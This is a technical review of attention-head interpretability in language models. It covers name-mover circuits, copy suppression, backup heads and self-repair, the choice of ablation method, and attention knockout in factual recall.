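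Four heads in layers 7 and 8, the S-inhibition heads ("S" is for the subject, John), then carry the result to the last position, "to". From there, they attend to the second "John" with an average weight of 0.51. The heads make the model less likely to answer "John", although a reader of their attention maps might infer the opposite. When Wang and colleagues patched the path from these heads to the name movers' queries, the name movers attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary".

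The S-inhibition heads write two kinds of information: which name repeats, and where its first occurrence is. To separate the two, Wang and colleagues replaced the heads' outputs with outputs from altered sentences. Swapping the first two names, for example, leaves "John" as the repeated name but puts its first occurrence where "Mary" stands in the original. These are the resulting logit differences, where a negative number means that the model preferred "John":

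| Name marked as repeated | Position of the first "John" | Position of "Mary" |
|---|---|---|
| John | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| An unrelated name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Mary | 1.77 | −3.16 |

Only the wrong position, not the wrong name, was enough to reverse the answer. The position information comes from the duplicate-token and induction heads. Patching those heads with outputs that had the wrong position caused at least 88 per cent of the drop from patching the S-inhibition heads. Patching them with outputs from a sentence with a different repeated name in the same positions caused less than 8 per cent of it. So the link from "to" to the second "John" mostly carries information about another position in the sentence, which the attention map does not show.

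The three name movers, heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (layer number, then head number, both counted from 0), act last. They attend from the last position, where the S-inhibition heads have written their output, and give "Mary" an average attention weight of 0.59.

The full circuit has 26 heads, including backups that take over when the name movers are missing. When Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of all other heads with averages from three-name sentences, the model kept 87 per cent of its logit difference. If the model relies on repetition, as the circuit suggests, repeating "Mary" should cause more errors. Adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" raised the share of cases in which the model preferred the wrong name from 0.7 to 23.4 per cent. Adding a sentence about John instead lowered it to 0.4 per cent.

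The account is still incomplete. Wang and colleagues searched for sets of heads whose removal would affect the circuit and the full model differently, and found sets that left the two logit differences up to 3.09 apart. They also kept the feed-forward layers intact. Replacing the outputs of all but the first of these layers with averages reduced the logit difference to −1.1, so the 26 heads depend on feed-forward layers whose role the circuit diagram does not show.

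### Testing what a name mover writes

The attention maps suggested that the name movers copy "Mary" into the answer. Wang and colleagues checked this with two tests of the heads' output.

On real sentences, the attention a name mover gave to a name correlated strongly with the amount its output added to that name's score. The correlation was above 0.81 for both "Mary" and "John". A name mover that attends to the wrong name therefore tends to promote it.

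The other test used the OV map and did not depend on where the head attended. The researchers took the vector at a name's position after the first feed-forward layer, multiplied it by the head's OV map, and converted the result into scores for all tokens in the vocabulary. This simulates a head that gives the name all its attention. They counted the name as copied if it was among the five highest-scoring tokens. All three name movers copied more than 95 per cent of names, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head.

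The OV test uses vectors from the start of the model, whereas name movers read vectors that eight or more further layers have changed. The correlation on real sentences avoids this mismatch because it uses the vectors that the heads read. Together, the tests are good evidence for copying.

### Negative name movers

Path patching also picked out heads 10.7 and 11.10, which Wang and colleagues called negative name movers. Patching either head strongly raised the logit difference, whereas patching a name mover lowered it. Like name movers, these heads attend to "Mary" from the last position. When Wang and colleagues repeated the copying test with the sign of the OV map reversed, the heads scored 98 per cent, compared with 12 per cent for an average head. The negative name movers therefore lower the score of "Mary" when they attend to it.

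As their attention maps show, all five heads read from "Mary" at the last position, and path patching confirms that what they write there changes the answer. But the maps don't show whether a head makes the answer more or less likely. Adding up the attention to "Mary" over the five heads would therefore count two heads that make the answer less likely as support for it.

Removing both negative heads from the circuit raised its logit difference to 4.07, above the full model's 3.56. Wang and colleagues guessed that the negative heads make the model less confident, which lowers its loss when it is wrong.

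### Copy suppression

In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) studied head 10.7 on ordinary text, where sentences about Mary and John are rare. They propose that it corrects a common error, in which earlier parts of the model predict a word because it has already appeared. After "All's fair in love and", for example, those parts predict "love". Head 10.7 attends back to "love" and lowers its score, which leaves more probability for "war".

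To check what the head writes, they used its weights to calculate how attending to each token in the vocabulary would change the score of every token. For 84.7 per cent of tokens, the token itself was among the ten the head would suppress most. Most of the exceptions they list are function words such as "of" and "the". On real text, when the head gave a token more than 10 per cent of its attention, that token was among the ten most suppressed 78.2 per cent of the time. Often the head suppressed a related form even more strongly, such as "prison" after "prisons".

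They tested where the head attends in a similar way. They used the direction in the residual stream that raises the model's output score for a given token as the query, and the early vectors of all tokens in the vocabulary as the keys. For 95.7 per cent of tokens, the matching key got the highest attention score. So the head's weights direct its attention to earlier copies of whatever token the model is about to predict.

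These tests examine the weights under simplified conditions. To find out how much of the head's behaviour they account for, McDougall and colleagues deleted everything else it does. They kept its output only from the 5 per cent of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly at that point, and only the part of that output that lowered the token's own score. They then compared the model's predictions with those of the intact model, using the Kullback-Leibler divergence $D$, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical:

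$$\text{effect explained} = 1 - \frac{D_{\text{suppression only}}}{D_{\text{head removed}}}$$

The result was 76.9 per cent averaged over a large sample of web text, and 88.1 per cent for the 1 per cent of predictions on which the head mattered most.

The 76.9 per cent figure depends on the measure. Copy suppression explained only 45 per cent when McDougall and colleagues used the absolute change in the model's loss, its penalty for wrong predictions. Their procedure restricts where a head reads and what it writes, and these two halves also preserved more than 50 per cent of the effect of many other late heads. Head 10.7 scored highest, but some of its 76.9 per cent may therefore reflect a lenient test. Copy suppression is still a better description than "negative name mover", because it covers text without names and predicts which token the head will act on.

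In the sentence about Mary and John, head 10.7 attends to "Mary" rather than "John" mainly because name movers 9.6 and 9.9 have already written "Mary" at the last position. The strong link to "Mary" in its attention map is therefore partly a result of the answer the model computed one layer earlier.

The account of what the head writes is stronger than the account of why it attends where it does, because it is less clear exactly what the head picks up from the name movers. When McDougall and colleagues recomputed its attention using only the direction that raises each token's score, they recovered 25 per cent of the head's effect, or 61 per cent after adjusting for related words and for differences between tokens. In the name task, the rest of the name movers' output mattered slightly more than this direction.

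### Why a head attends where it does

An attention weight can be traced to its causes in earlier layers. Because $x_i$ is a sum of the outputs $o_{c,i}$ that earlier components $c$ wrote at position $i$, the score splits into one term for each component:

$$s_{ij} = \sum_c \frac{(o_{c,i}W_Q)\cdot(x_jW_K)}{\sqrt{d_k}}$$

The key side splits in the same way, and the formula again leaves out layer normalisation. Suppose a name mover would otherwise score "Mary" and "John" equally and give each half of its attention. If an S-inhibition head contributes −2.2 to the score for "John", the weights become 0.9 and 0.1. The map now shows strong attention to "Mary", although the S-inhibition head changed only the score for "John".

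Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026), in *Every Component Is a Lookup*, used this kind of splitting to trace a model's answer backwards from a single run, without patching. At each head, they divided the credit for the answer among the earlier components that shaped its queries, keys and values. On 100 name sentences, with the first layer excluded, their method recovered the links that Wang and colleagues had found by path patching. S-inhibition heads ranked first among the influences on the name movers' queries and appeared among them every time, but typically ranked tenth among the influences on the keys. Duplicate-token and induction heads were the main influences on the S-inhibition heads' values.

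When Chen and colleagues included the first layer, its heads dominated the top of the rankings, even on sentences with three names, none repeated. On those sentences, the heads in the circuit lost most of their credit. A component can therefore make a large, roughly constant contribution to every answer without having anything to do with the task.

In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) trace individual attention weights to their causes using a method called ACC++. The method splits each earlier component's output into pieces, along the directions to which the head's queries and keys are sensitive. It ranks the pieces by their effect on the attention weight, then removes them one at a time, starting with the most important, until the weight falls below a threshold. The removed pieces are the signals that caused the head to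 attend there. They need not be what caused the model's answer, although removing them often affected the answer too.

The signals depend on the order of the names. In "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four heads mark "Kelly" with a signal that a language model described as "second item in a parallel pair". An S-inhibition head writes a matching signal at "to", and name mover 9.9 attends to "Kelly" because the two match. When the answer comes first, as "Mary" does, this marker doesn't help, and 9.9 relies on more general cues about sentence structure. The summed query signals in the two cases point in partly opposite directions. An attention map shows 9.9 attending to the right name in both cases, but not that it found the name in different ways.

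The descriptions are less certain than the signals. Franco and colleagues had a language model write a description of each signal and a judge model check it against text that strongly activated the signal and against random text. The judge could reliably tell the two kinds of text apart for 63 per cent of signals in GPT-2 small, 50 per cent in Pythia-160M and 31 per cent in Gemma-2 2B. Passing this weak test shows only that a description is better than noise, and Franco and colleagues call the interpretations suggestive.

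A larger model provides a clearer example of a head attending to a word for reasons unrelated to the word. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that the AI company Anthropic built to examine heads, and applies it to the company's model Claude Haiku 3.5. The tool splits attention scores and head outputs into features, which are directions that a separately trained network has learned to pick out and that often correspond to a recognisable concept. In a text about a trip to Zambia, one head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the word "a", in "we've had a real laugh", with a weight of 0.87. The score came from features for Ivory Coast on the query side and Zambia on the key side. The Zambia features were present at "a" because an earlier head had attended from there to "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian charity, and written them at "a".

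Luger and colleagues tested this by changing the country. With "Zambia" in place of "Ivory Coast", the weight on "a" fell to 0.08. With 51 other African countries, the median was 0.27. The head seems to link a place to something that doesn't belong with it. They also used 185 sentences that listed five cities as belonging to one country, although one of the five did not. In 98 per cent of them, the country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any of the others. But many of the head's strongest examples in ordinary text did not clearly fit this pattern, and Luger and colleagues claim to understand only part of what it does. They observe that a head's behaviour on a narrow task rarely matches its behaviour on text in general, as was already the case with the negative name movers.

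### The repeated name in larger models

Wang and colleagues looked only briefly beyond GPT-2 small. In GPT-2 medium, a few heads again affected the answer directly, but some did not attend to either name. Chen and colleagues tested a different consequence of the circuit on five open language models from the Pythia family, with between 160 million and 6.9 billion parameters. If the second "John" triggers the suppression of "John", the two occurrences should affect the name's score differently, even though they are the same token.

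Their method can trace credit back to the input and give each token a positive or negative share. It divides a head's credit by how much each position added to the head's output, not by attention weight alone. This matters because of attention sinks. When they divided credit by attention weight in GPT-2 small, the first position received the most credit on 32 per cent of name sentences, compared with none under their usual method.

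The table gives the credit for preferring "John" to "Mary", as a percentage of all positive credit. For comparison, the last column gives the third name's credit for predicting itself in sentences with three different names, where the third name takes the place of the second "John".

| Pythia model | First "John" | Second "John" | Third name, no repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160M | +26.2 | +1.5 | +30.9 |
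| 410M | +48.8 | −18.1 | +19.9 |
| 1.4B | +41.3 | −39.6 | +15.5 |
| 2.8B | +35.1 | +3.4 | +32.5 |
| 6.9B | +33.9 | −29.3 | +14.7 |

In all five models, the second "John" contributed less to the prediction of "John" than the first did, and less than a new name in the same position contributed to its own prediction. In three of the models, the second "John" made a negative contribution. The pattern was weaker at 2.8 billion parameters than at 1.4 billion, so it did not strengthen steadily with size.

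These results fit the circuit in GPT-2 small, but they don't show that the larger models have the same one. In this test, Chen and colleagues measured contributions but didn't remove anything to test whether it was causally necessary. The two families also seem to differ. McDougall and colleagues found a weaker form of copy suppression in Pythia models. Franco and colleagues found that the circuits in GPT-2 small fell into two groups according to the order of the names, while those in Pythia-160M varied more with the wording of the template.

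## Removed heads whose work other heads take over

Three name movers in GPT-2 small copy "Mary" into the answer to the sentence about Mary and John, but when Wang and colleagues removed all three at once, the logit difference fell by only 5 per cent. They searched again for heads that directly affected the answer and found that others had taken over the copying. They called the eight with the largest effects backup name movers. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) repeated the removal in *Conditional Co-Ablation* and measured a larger fall in the logit difference, from 2.57 to 2.29, or 11 per cent.

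These results are consistent with the path patching that identified the name movers. Path patching holds the other heads at their original outputs, so backup heads can't compensate, whereas an ordinary ablation lets every later part of the model recompute.

### Two heads that can do the same work

Suppose head A adds 3 to the answer's score. Head B, in a later layer, adds 3 only when A is silent.

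| Removed | A adds | B adds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| A | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| B | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| A and B | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Removing head A or head B alone changes nothing, but removing both lowers the score by 3 points. If a part is necessary when removing it changes the output, then the pair is necessary but neither head is. A is not necessary even though it supplied all 3 points in the intact model. It becomes necessary once B is removed, so whether a head is necessary depends on which other heads are working.

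The information can be necessary even when neither head is. If both heads copy the name they find at the position of "Mary", putting a different name there changes both heads' outputs. If B gets the name from somewhere else, the answer may not depend on A's link to "Mary", though it still depends on the name. In both cases, A's attention map shows a strong link to "Mary" that does carry the answer.

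The example also fits in a formula. Let $a$ and $b$ be 1 when heads A and B work and 0 when they don't:

$$\text{score} = 3\,[\,a + (1-a)\,b\,]$$

While $a = 1$, the score is 3 whatever $b$ is, so removing B or changing it slightly has no effect. When $a = 0$, the score is $3b$. Gong and colleagues use a formula of this form to prove that a backup head and an irrelevant head can have the same activity and gradient in the intact model, and the same effect when removed alone, so that only removing A tells them apart.

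Testing heads one at a time can therefore make a model look more redundant than it is. Kadem and Zheng describe a 2019 study by Michel and colleagues, who removed BERT's 144 heads individually and found that most contributed little. That doesn't show the model could lose all of those heads together. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) shows a related problem with activation patching, which assigns an effect to one component that also includes its interactions with others. In GPT-2's name circuit, the method either missed components whose importance depended on the state of others or made them appear more important than they were.

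Wang and colleagues designed two tests of a circuit with such cases in mind. A circuit is complete if it responds like the full model when both lose the same heads. A circuit with A but not B fails this test, because the full model still works without A and the circuit doesn't. A circuit is minimal if every head in it matters after some set of other heads is removed. B passes because it matters once A is removed. All 26 heads in the name circuit passed, although some changed the logit difference by only about 1 per cent of its original value.

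### What happens when the name movers are gone

Gong and colleagues found that the eight backup heads together already contributed 0.57 directly to the logit difference before the name movers were removed, and 1.68 afterward. Removing the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

To test whether the increase helps preserve the answer, the researchers removed the name movers and held the backups at their original outputs. This lowered the logit difference by a further 0.57, which is good evidence that the backups' response matters. But this drop was only about half of the 1.11 points that the backups had added, so other parts of the model may have compensated for this intervention too.

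You could not have picked out the eight heads as a group from the intact model's attention maps. Wang and colleagues found that four behaved much like name movers. Two attended equally to both names and copied both, one preferred the first "John", and one seemed to copy the subject of the clause, which is also "John". So some of the heads that keep the model answering "Mary" when other heads are removed normally support "John" at least as much.

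Gong and colleagues looked for such heads without knowing them in advance. They measured the effect of removing each head, both with the name movers present and with them gone, and ranked the heads by how much the effect grew. A randomly chosen backup ranked above a randomly chosen other head 94 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent when they ranked heads by the effect of removing each one alone. When they instead removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the backups ranked no higher than expected by chance. The backups therefore respond to the loss of the name movers in particular.

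The method requires a researcher to choose which heads to remove first. It is also less informative outside this circuit. In twelve further tests covering four types of head, the average rank correlation between a head's growth and the repair it provided was only 0.12.

Backup heads explain only part of the compensation for the missing name movers. McDougall and colleagues attribute 39 per cent of it to the two negative heads, which respond to what the name movers write. When the name movers are removed, the negative heads attend to "Mary" less and lower its score less.

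This kind of compensation happens without another component taking over the removed head's work. Suppose a head adds 1 to the answer's score and a later component responds by subtracting 0.7, for a net contribution of 0.3. Removing the head also removes the response, so the score falls by only 0.3. Removing the later component as well would cause no further loss, whereas removing a backup would. A joint ablation can therefore distinguish the two cases, but a small effect from a single ablation can't.

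Removing heads together can also do less damage than the sum of removing them separately. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) removed induction heads from several language models and measured how much worse they became at predicting a block of random tokens the second time it appeared. Removing the five strongest induction heads eliminated between 3.6 and 63.7 per cent of the benefit of repetition, depending on the model. In four models, the damage from removing these five plus the damage from removing a larger group that excluded them came to well over the damage from removing both groups together. We would expect this if the heads work in series, because once one step is removed, removing another does no further harm.

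In Pythia-2.8B, the larger group contained 443 of the model's 1,024 heads, and removing it eliminated 97.1 per cent of the benefit. Removing an equally large set of other heads eliminated only 2.9 per cent. This shows that the group was necessary, but not which of its heads produced the benefit.

### The Hydra effect

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar compensation in a much larger model. They studied a 7-billion-parameter language model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family, using 1,209 factual prompts such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". They removed whole attention or feed-forward layers rather than single heads, replacing each layer's output with its output on other prompts.

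Researchers compared each layer's direct effect on the answer's score with the total effect of removing that layer. They expected the total effect to be at least as large, because removing a layer can also damage the layers that depend on it. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect.

To find out why, they measured what every later layer contributed before and after the removal. In their examples, when an attention layer was removed, one later attention layer contributed more to the answer, while the other attention layers hardly changed. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when it lost one. Some late feed-forward layers that had been lowering the answer's score also lowered it less. At the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, the two responses together restored about 70 per cent of the lost score.

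After ablations in earlier layers, most of the compensation came from attention, but after ablations at layer 23 of 32, almost all of it came from feed-forward layers that stopped lowering the score. At that layer, the direct effect of the removed attention layer predicted 92 per cent of the variation in compensation between prompts. Removing the earliest layers did a lot of damage even though they added almost nothing to the answer directly, so they mattered because later layers used their output.

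The experiment does not show which heads compensated, or whether the same ones did so on different prompts. It tracked only the score of the answer, and McGrath and colleagues note that the responding layers may also restore other information the missing layer would have supplied.

### Self-repair after the loss of one head

In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) tested the removal of single heads on ordinary text instead of a narrow task. They define self-repair as the change in the correct token's score minus the change in the removed head's direct effect on that score. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the score and removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

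They measured this for every head of Pythia-1B on a million tokens and ran similar tests on other models. Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair, though it was usually incomplete. For the same head, it ranged from almost none on some tokens to more than the head's original contribution on others, where the model did better without the head. An average such as "70 per cent restored" may therefore be accurate for few individual answers.

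Self-repair also occurred in the last layer of Pythia-1B, where no later attention or feed-forward layer could respond. Rushing and Nanda traced this to layer normalisation. Before computing the final scores, the model divides the residual stream by a factor $S$ proportional to its length. Removing a head often shortens the residual stream, which gives a smaller factor $S'$ and makes everything that remains count for more. If $\Delta D$ is the change in the head's direct effect, and no later part responds,

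$$\Delta\text{score} = \left(\frac{S}{S'}-1\right)\times\text{score} \;+\; \frac{S}{S'}\times\Delta D$$

Suppose the correct token has a score of 10, the head contributes 0.5 of it, and removing the head makes $S/S'$ equal to 1.02. The score changes by 0.02 × 10 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.31, so rescaling hides almost 40 per cent of the 0.5 loss. If the score had been 30, it would have risen by 0.09, and a head that raised the correct token's score would appear to lower it.

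Rescaling affects the logit difference less, because it multiplies both answers' scores. The same 2 per cent adds only about 0.05 to a difference of 2.57. Rescaling also explains little of the backups' response in the name task. When Gong and colleagues fixed the normalisation factors at their original values, the backups' importance still grew about 80 per cent as much.

Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling makes up for around 30 per cent of a head's direct effect on average across many layers. They treat the figure as a rough indication. The ratios behind it are noisy, and the authors limited them to between 0 and 100 per cent. Cutting off the negative values could raise the average.

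They also found individual feed-forward neurons that, like the negative heads, lowered the correct token's score less after a head was removed. A few neurons often had large effects. In Llama-7B, which has 11,008 neurons in each layer, the neuron that compensated most for one head made up for at least 10 per cent of that head's direct effect on more than 40 per cent of the tokens tested. But the neurons differed between prompts. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten largest contributors on more than 16 per cent of tokens.

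### Why compensation occurs at all

Wang and colleagues guessed that backups come from dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training and so favors networks that work without them. But the Chinchilla model was trained without dropout and still compensated. Dropout is therefore not required, although it may have contributed to the backups in GPT-2.

The effect is puzzling in models trained without dropout, because they never lose a head in normal use. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training itself may sometimes break a component, which would favor robustness. Rushing and Nanda consider the iterative inference hypothesis, in which each layer corrects the remaining errors in a draft answer held in the residual stream. Several heads may be able to copy a name, but once the earliest has done so, the rest have nothing left to correct.

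Some of their evidence supports this hypothesis. Backup name movers also copy names in ordinary text when nothing has been removed, and they began copying in the name task when they received the residual stream that the name movers normally read. Some heads also contributed less when the researchers added the head's own output to its input, as if the work were already done. But Rushing and Nanda report that other heads don't seem to take over for induction heads and previous-token heads, so the hypothesis probably doesn't apply to every kind of head.

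More recent work suggests that some compensation is a by-product of what layers normally do. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared the vectors that successive layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, each layer in roughly the first two-thirds of the model tended to add a vector that partly opposed the previous layer's, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. This pattern was absent early in pretraining and developed later.

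They then changed how much of one layer's output reached the next. Doubling it made the next layer oppose it more strongly. Removing it often made the next layer write in the direction of the missing output, most strongly in the earlier layers. A layer that normally cancels part of its input could therefore look like a backup under ablation. But Patrawala and colleagues caution that the response to removal may have a separate cause. They also found no such cancellation in GPT-2, so cancellation can't explain the backup name movers.

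### Zeros, averages and values from other inputs

Some apparent self-repair may come from the ablation itself, because later components respond differently depending on what replaces a head's output. Wang and colleagues found that zero ablation gave noisy results, perhaps because later components rely on the head's average output as a constant.

Mean ablation keeps the constant part of a head's output and removes only what varies between the inputs used for the average. The choice of inputs determines what information the head loses. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with three different names, because an average over ordinary name sentences would still indicate that a name repeats. They also averaged within each template, because the same position can hold a verb in one template and a noun in another.

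Resample ablation replaces a head's output with the output the same head produces on another input. The replacement is a vector the head produces, whereas an average may match no real output. But it can carry information from the other input, such as a different name, and results vary with the input chosen. McGrath and colleagues found considerable variation and used 15 replacement prompts for each test.

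The three methods also affect layer normalisation differently. Rushing and Nanda removed one late head in Pythia-160M and looked at the tokens where it had contributed most. Zero ablation amplified the rest of the residual stream on all of these tokens, mean ablation on 98.75 per cent and resample ablation on 90.66 per cent. Zero-ablating another head in the last layer sometimes raised the correct token's score even though the head had been supporting it. Rushing and Nanda recommend avoiding zero ablation or fixing the normalisation factor, and suggest path patching as an alternative to replacing a whole head. None of the three methods prevents a backup from responding, so joint ablations are still needed even with a better replacement value.

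### Controls for single-head ablations

Before interpreting an ablation, a researcher also has to check that it removed the intended head. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, compared two ways of zeroing a head in GPT-2 small. The model joins the outputs of a layer's 12 heads end to end, giving each head 64 of the 768 entries, and multiplies the result by the output matrix. Setting a head's 64 entries to zero before the multiplication removes that head. Setting 64 entries to zero afterwards removes a small part of every head's contribution, because the matrix has already mixed them. Huang found existing code that used the second method to try to remove single heads.

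Huang tested both versions on a copying task. The prompt gave four unrelated words, then repeated the first three, and the model had to supply the fourth. The effects of the two versions across all 144 heads were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.057), and their lists of the five most important heads did not overlap. A study using the faulty version would have reported real changes in the output but attributed them to the wrong heads.

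Accuracy can also hide the effect of removing a head. GPT-2 small got 99.5 per cent of the copying examples right and none of the arithmetic examples that Huang used for comparison. Accuracy can't fall below zero, and a model that scores near 100 per cent can become much less confident and still choose the right word. Huang therefore measured the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right answer.

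With the correct ablation, Huang selected the five heads with the largest effects on half of the copying examples and tested them on the other half. Removing one of them lowered the log-probability by 0.412 on average, which reduces the probability by about a third. The average drop was 0.029 for randomly chosen heads and 0.051 for other heads from the same layers. None of 1,000 random draws of either kind had as large an effect as the five selected heads. The ranking of all 144 heads was nearly the same on both halves (a rank correlation of 0.974), so the selection was not due to chance.

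These controls show that the five heads matter more than most for copying, but they don't show that copying is their particular function. Removing them also damaged arithmetic, by about 0.27 on average. The extra damage to copying was 0.139 (p = 0.078 compared with random sets of heads). When Huang repeated the experiment with 500 examples per task instead of 200, the difference shrank to 0.056 (p = 0.274). In DistilGPT2, a smaller relative of the model, removing the selected heads damaged copying clearly more than arithmetic (p = 0.001).

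The positions of the heads in GPT-2 small also suggest a more general role. Three of the five are in the first layer, which cannot contain induction heads because these rely on information written by an earlier layer. Huang does not claim that the five heads perform the copying. Huang used only zero ablation, so some of the measured damage may come from giving later layers unfamiliar values. Huang also removed heads one at a time, so any head whose work another head could take over would have ranked low.

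A positive result with such controls is therefore evidence that the output depends on the head, for the inputs and replacement values tested. Showing that the head performs a particular task also requires evidence that removing it harms that task more than others, and an account of what it reads and writes. The tests of copying provide this further evidence for the name movers, even though removing all three barely changes the answer.

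If removing a head does not change the model's answer, the result supports only the claim that the model can give the same answer without that head while everything else works. Even this requires that the ablation removed the right head and that the measure could have detected a loss. To conclude that the head did nothing, a researcher would also have to show that its direct contribution was negligible and that it still made no difference after its possible replacements were removed.

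## Blocking attention in factual recall

Removing a head takes away everything it writes, whichever positions it read from. To test one link on an attention map, a researcher can block that link and let the rest of the head run. In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) called this method attention knockout and used it to study how models complete factual sentences such as "Beats Music is owned by". The answer, "Apple", is not in the sentence, so a head can't copy it the way the name movers in GPT-2 copy "Mary". The model has to combine the subject, Beats Music, with the relation, ownership, and supply the answer from its parameters.

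### Which links the answer depends on

Attention knockout adds a term $M_{ij}$ to each score before the softmax:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}+M_{ij}}}{\sum_m e^{s_{im}+M_{im}}}, \qquad M_{ij} = \begin{cases} -\infty & \text{if the link is blocked}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Blocking attention applies the mask that normally hides later tokens to chosen links between positions, so position $i$ receives nothing from position $j$ in a given layer. Geva and colleagues blocked each link in all heads of a layer at once.

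The researchers tested a version of GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters and 48 layers, and GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters and 28 layers. Each model received about 1,200 sentences that it completed correctly. The researchers blocked attention from the last position to either the subject's tokens or the other earlier tokens, which express the relation. They did this in a window of neighbouring layers, 9 in GPT-2 and 5 in GPT-J, and moved the window through the model.

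Blocking attention from the last position to the subject tokens in the middle and upper layers lowered the answer's probability by up to 60 per cent. Blocking attention to the other tokens lowered it by 35 to 45 per cent, and this effect peaked in earlier layers. Within the subject, the last token mattered most. The prediction usually stayed the same when that was the only subject token the last position could attend to, but the answer's probability typically fell by 50 to 100 per cent when only a different subject token was available.

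Part of the 60 per cent drop came from blocking the first position of the sentence, which lowered the probability considerably whatever token stood there. In sentences that begin with the subject, blocking the subject also blocks this position. When Geva and colleagues left the first position open, the largest drop from blocking the subject was 40 per cent. They attribute the difference to a positional bias in GPT-like models, and the attention sinks described earlier would produce such a bias. The two peaks remained in clearly separate layers, so their order did not depend on the first position.

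### From the subject to the answer

Geva and colleagues infer three steps from these and further experiments:

1. The early layers, mainly their feed-forward parts, add information about the subject to the vector at its last token.
2. Information about the relation moves to the last position.
3. The last position reads the subject's last token, and attention heads extract the requested attribute from it.

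The knockouts show when the last position needs information from the subject, but not what that information is. To test separately what the vector at the subject's last token contains, the researchers multiplied it by the model's final matrix, as if predicting the next word from it, and took the 50 highest-scoring tokens. For "Iron Man", these included "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark". They then measured the attributes rate, which is the share of the 50 tokens that appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs mentioning the subject, leaving out common words. The rate approached 50 per cent in the upper layers at the subject's last token and was much lower at the other positions they checked. The average of the subject's input vectors gave a rate of 4.1 per cent in GPT-2 and 11.5 per cent in GPT-J.

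The attributes rate measures association more than knowledge of facts. Each subject had over 1,000 eligible tokens on average. For Sukarno, the first president of Indonesia, the top tokens included "Thailand" and "Bangkok" as well as "Indonesia" and "Jakarta". Geva and colleagues warn that the final matrix only approximates what a vector contains, especially in early layers.

One experiment tested where the associations came from by setting the feed-forward outputs at the subject's last token to zero in ten consecutive layers. In the early layers of GPT-2, this lowered the attributes rate at layer 40 by about 88 per cent. Doing the same to the attention outputs lowered it by less than 30 per cent. The source of the associations may differ between model families. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) confirms the role of early feed-forward layers in GPT-type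 models but finds that Qwen-type models rely more on attention.

The subject's vector could hold many associations that later layers don't use. For the third step, Geva and colleagues looked at what each attention layer wrote at the last position, and counted an extraction if the highest-scoring token in that output was the model's answer. In GPT-2, attention extracted the answer in at least one layer for 68.2 per cent of sentences, compared with 31.3 per cent for feed-forward layers. Blocking attention to the subject reduced the extraction rate for attention layers to 30.2 per cent. The answer ranked about 1,000th on average in the subject's own vector, so the heads were not just passing on that vector's top token.

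They tested whether the model uses the vector's content by giving later attention layers the subject's vectors from an early layer, before the model had added most of the associations. Extraction fell by up to 50 per cent. In 30.2 per cent of GPT-2's extractions, they also found a head whose OV map turned one of the subject's tokens directly into the answer, such as "iPod" into "Apple". However, they found no extraction by attention in almost a third of GPT-2's sentences.

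### Routes that a knockout leaves open

Blocking an attention link stops one position from reading another directly, but other positions can still read the source and pass its content on. Geva and colleagues blocked several layers at a time because, as they acknowledge, information may also have crossed in layers before the blocked ones.

Blocking attention from the last position to a source in every layer removes the direct links between them, but information can still reach the last position through relay tokens, which attend to the source and are later attended to themselves. In a model with 36 layers, counting all heads in a layer as one link, there are 36 direct links between the source and the last position. Each token between them adds 36 × 35 / 2 = 630 indirect routes, in which that token attends to the source in one layer and the last position attends to the token in a later one.

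In *Ask Twice, Look Twice*, Abhinandan, Galeotti and colleagues (2026) blocked all 36 direct links between the question and the answer position in Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that answers questions about images. When the question followed the image, this lowered accuracy only from 58.8 to 53.2 per cent. Blocking a random span of the same length changed accuracy by less than one point, so the direct links did matter. According to the researchers, the drop was small because the tokens between the question and the answer had already attended to the question and could relay its content.

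When the question came before the image, blocking the direct link to the question had almost no effect (+0.4 points), while blocking the link to the image lowered accuracy by 9.6 points. The question still influenced the image positions, which came after it and attended to it. Their vectors differed more from those for the image alone than they did when the question came last.

*How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) measured such relays by blocking attention from more and more tokens. Its model had to report a letter from an image, and the prompt named a shape. When the colon near the end of the prompt could not attend to the shape word, 99.7 per cent of answers were preserved. When the tokens in between could not attend to that word, 90.6 per cent were preserved. Only 32.6 per cent were preserved when the shape word and all later tokens could not attend to the image, and the study attributes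 these to instruction tokens before the shape word, which still could. The direct link from the colon to the shape word therefore barely mattered, even though the model depended heavily on information that passed through text tokens. *Back to the Question* (2026) builds this comparison into its design by blocking attention to the same image from the last position alone, then from all later text, then from every position outside that image.

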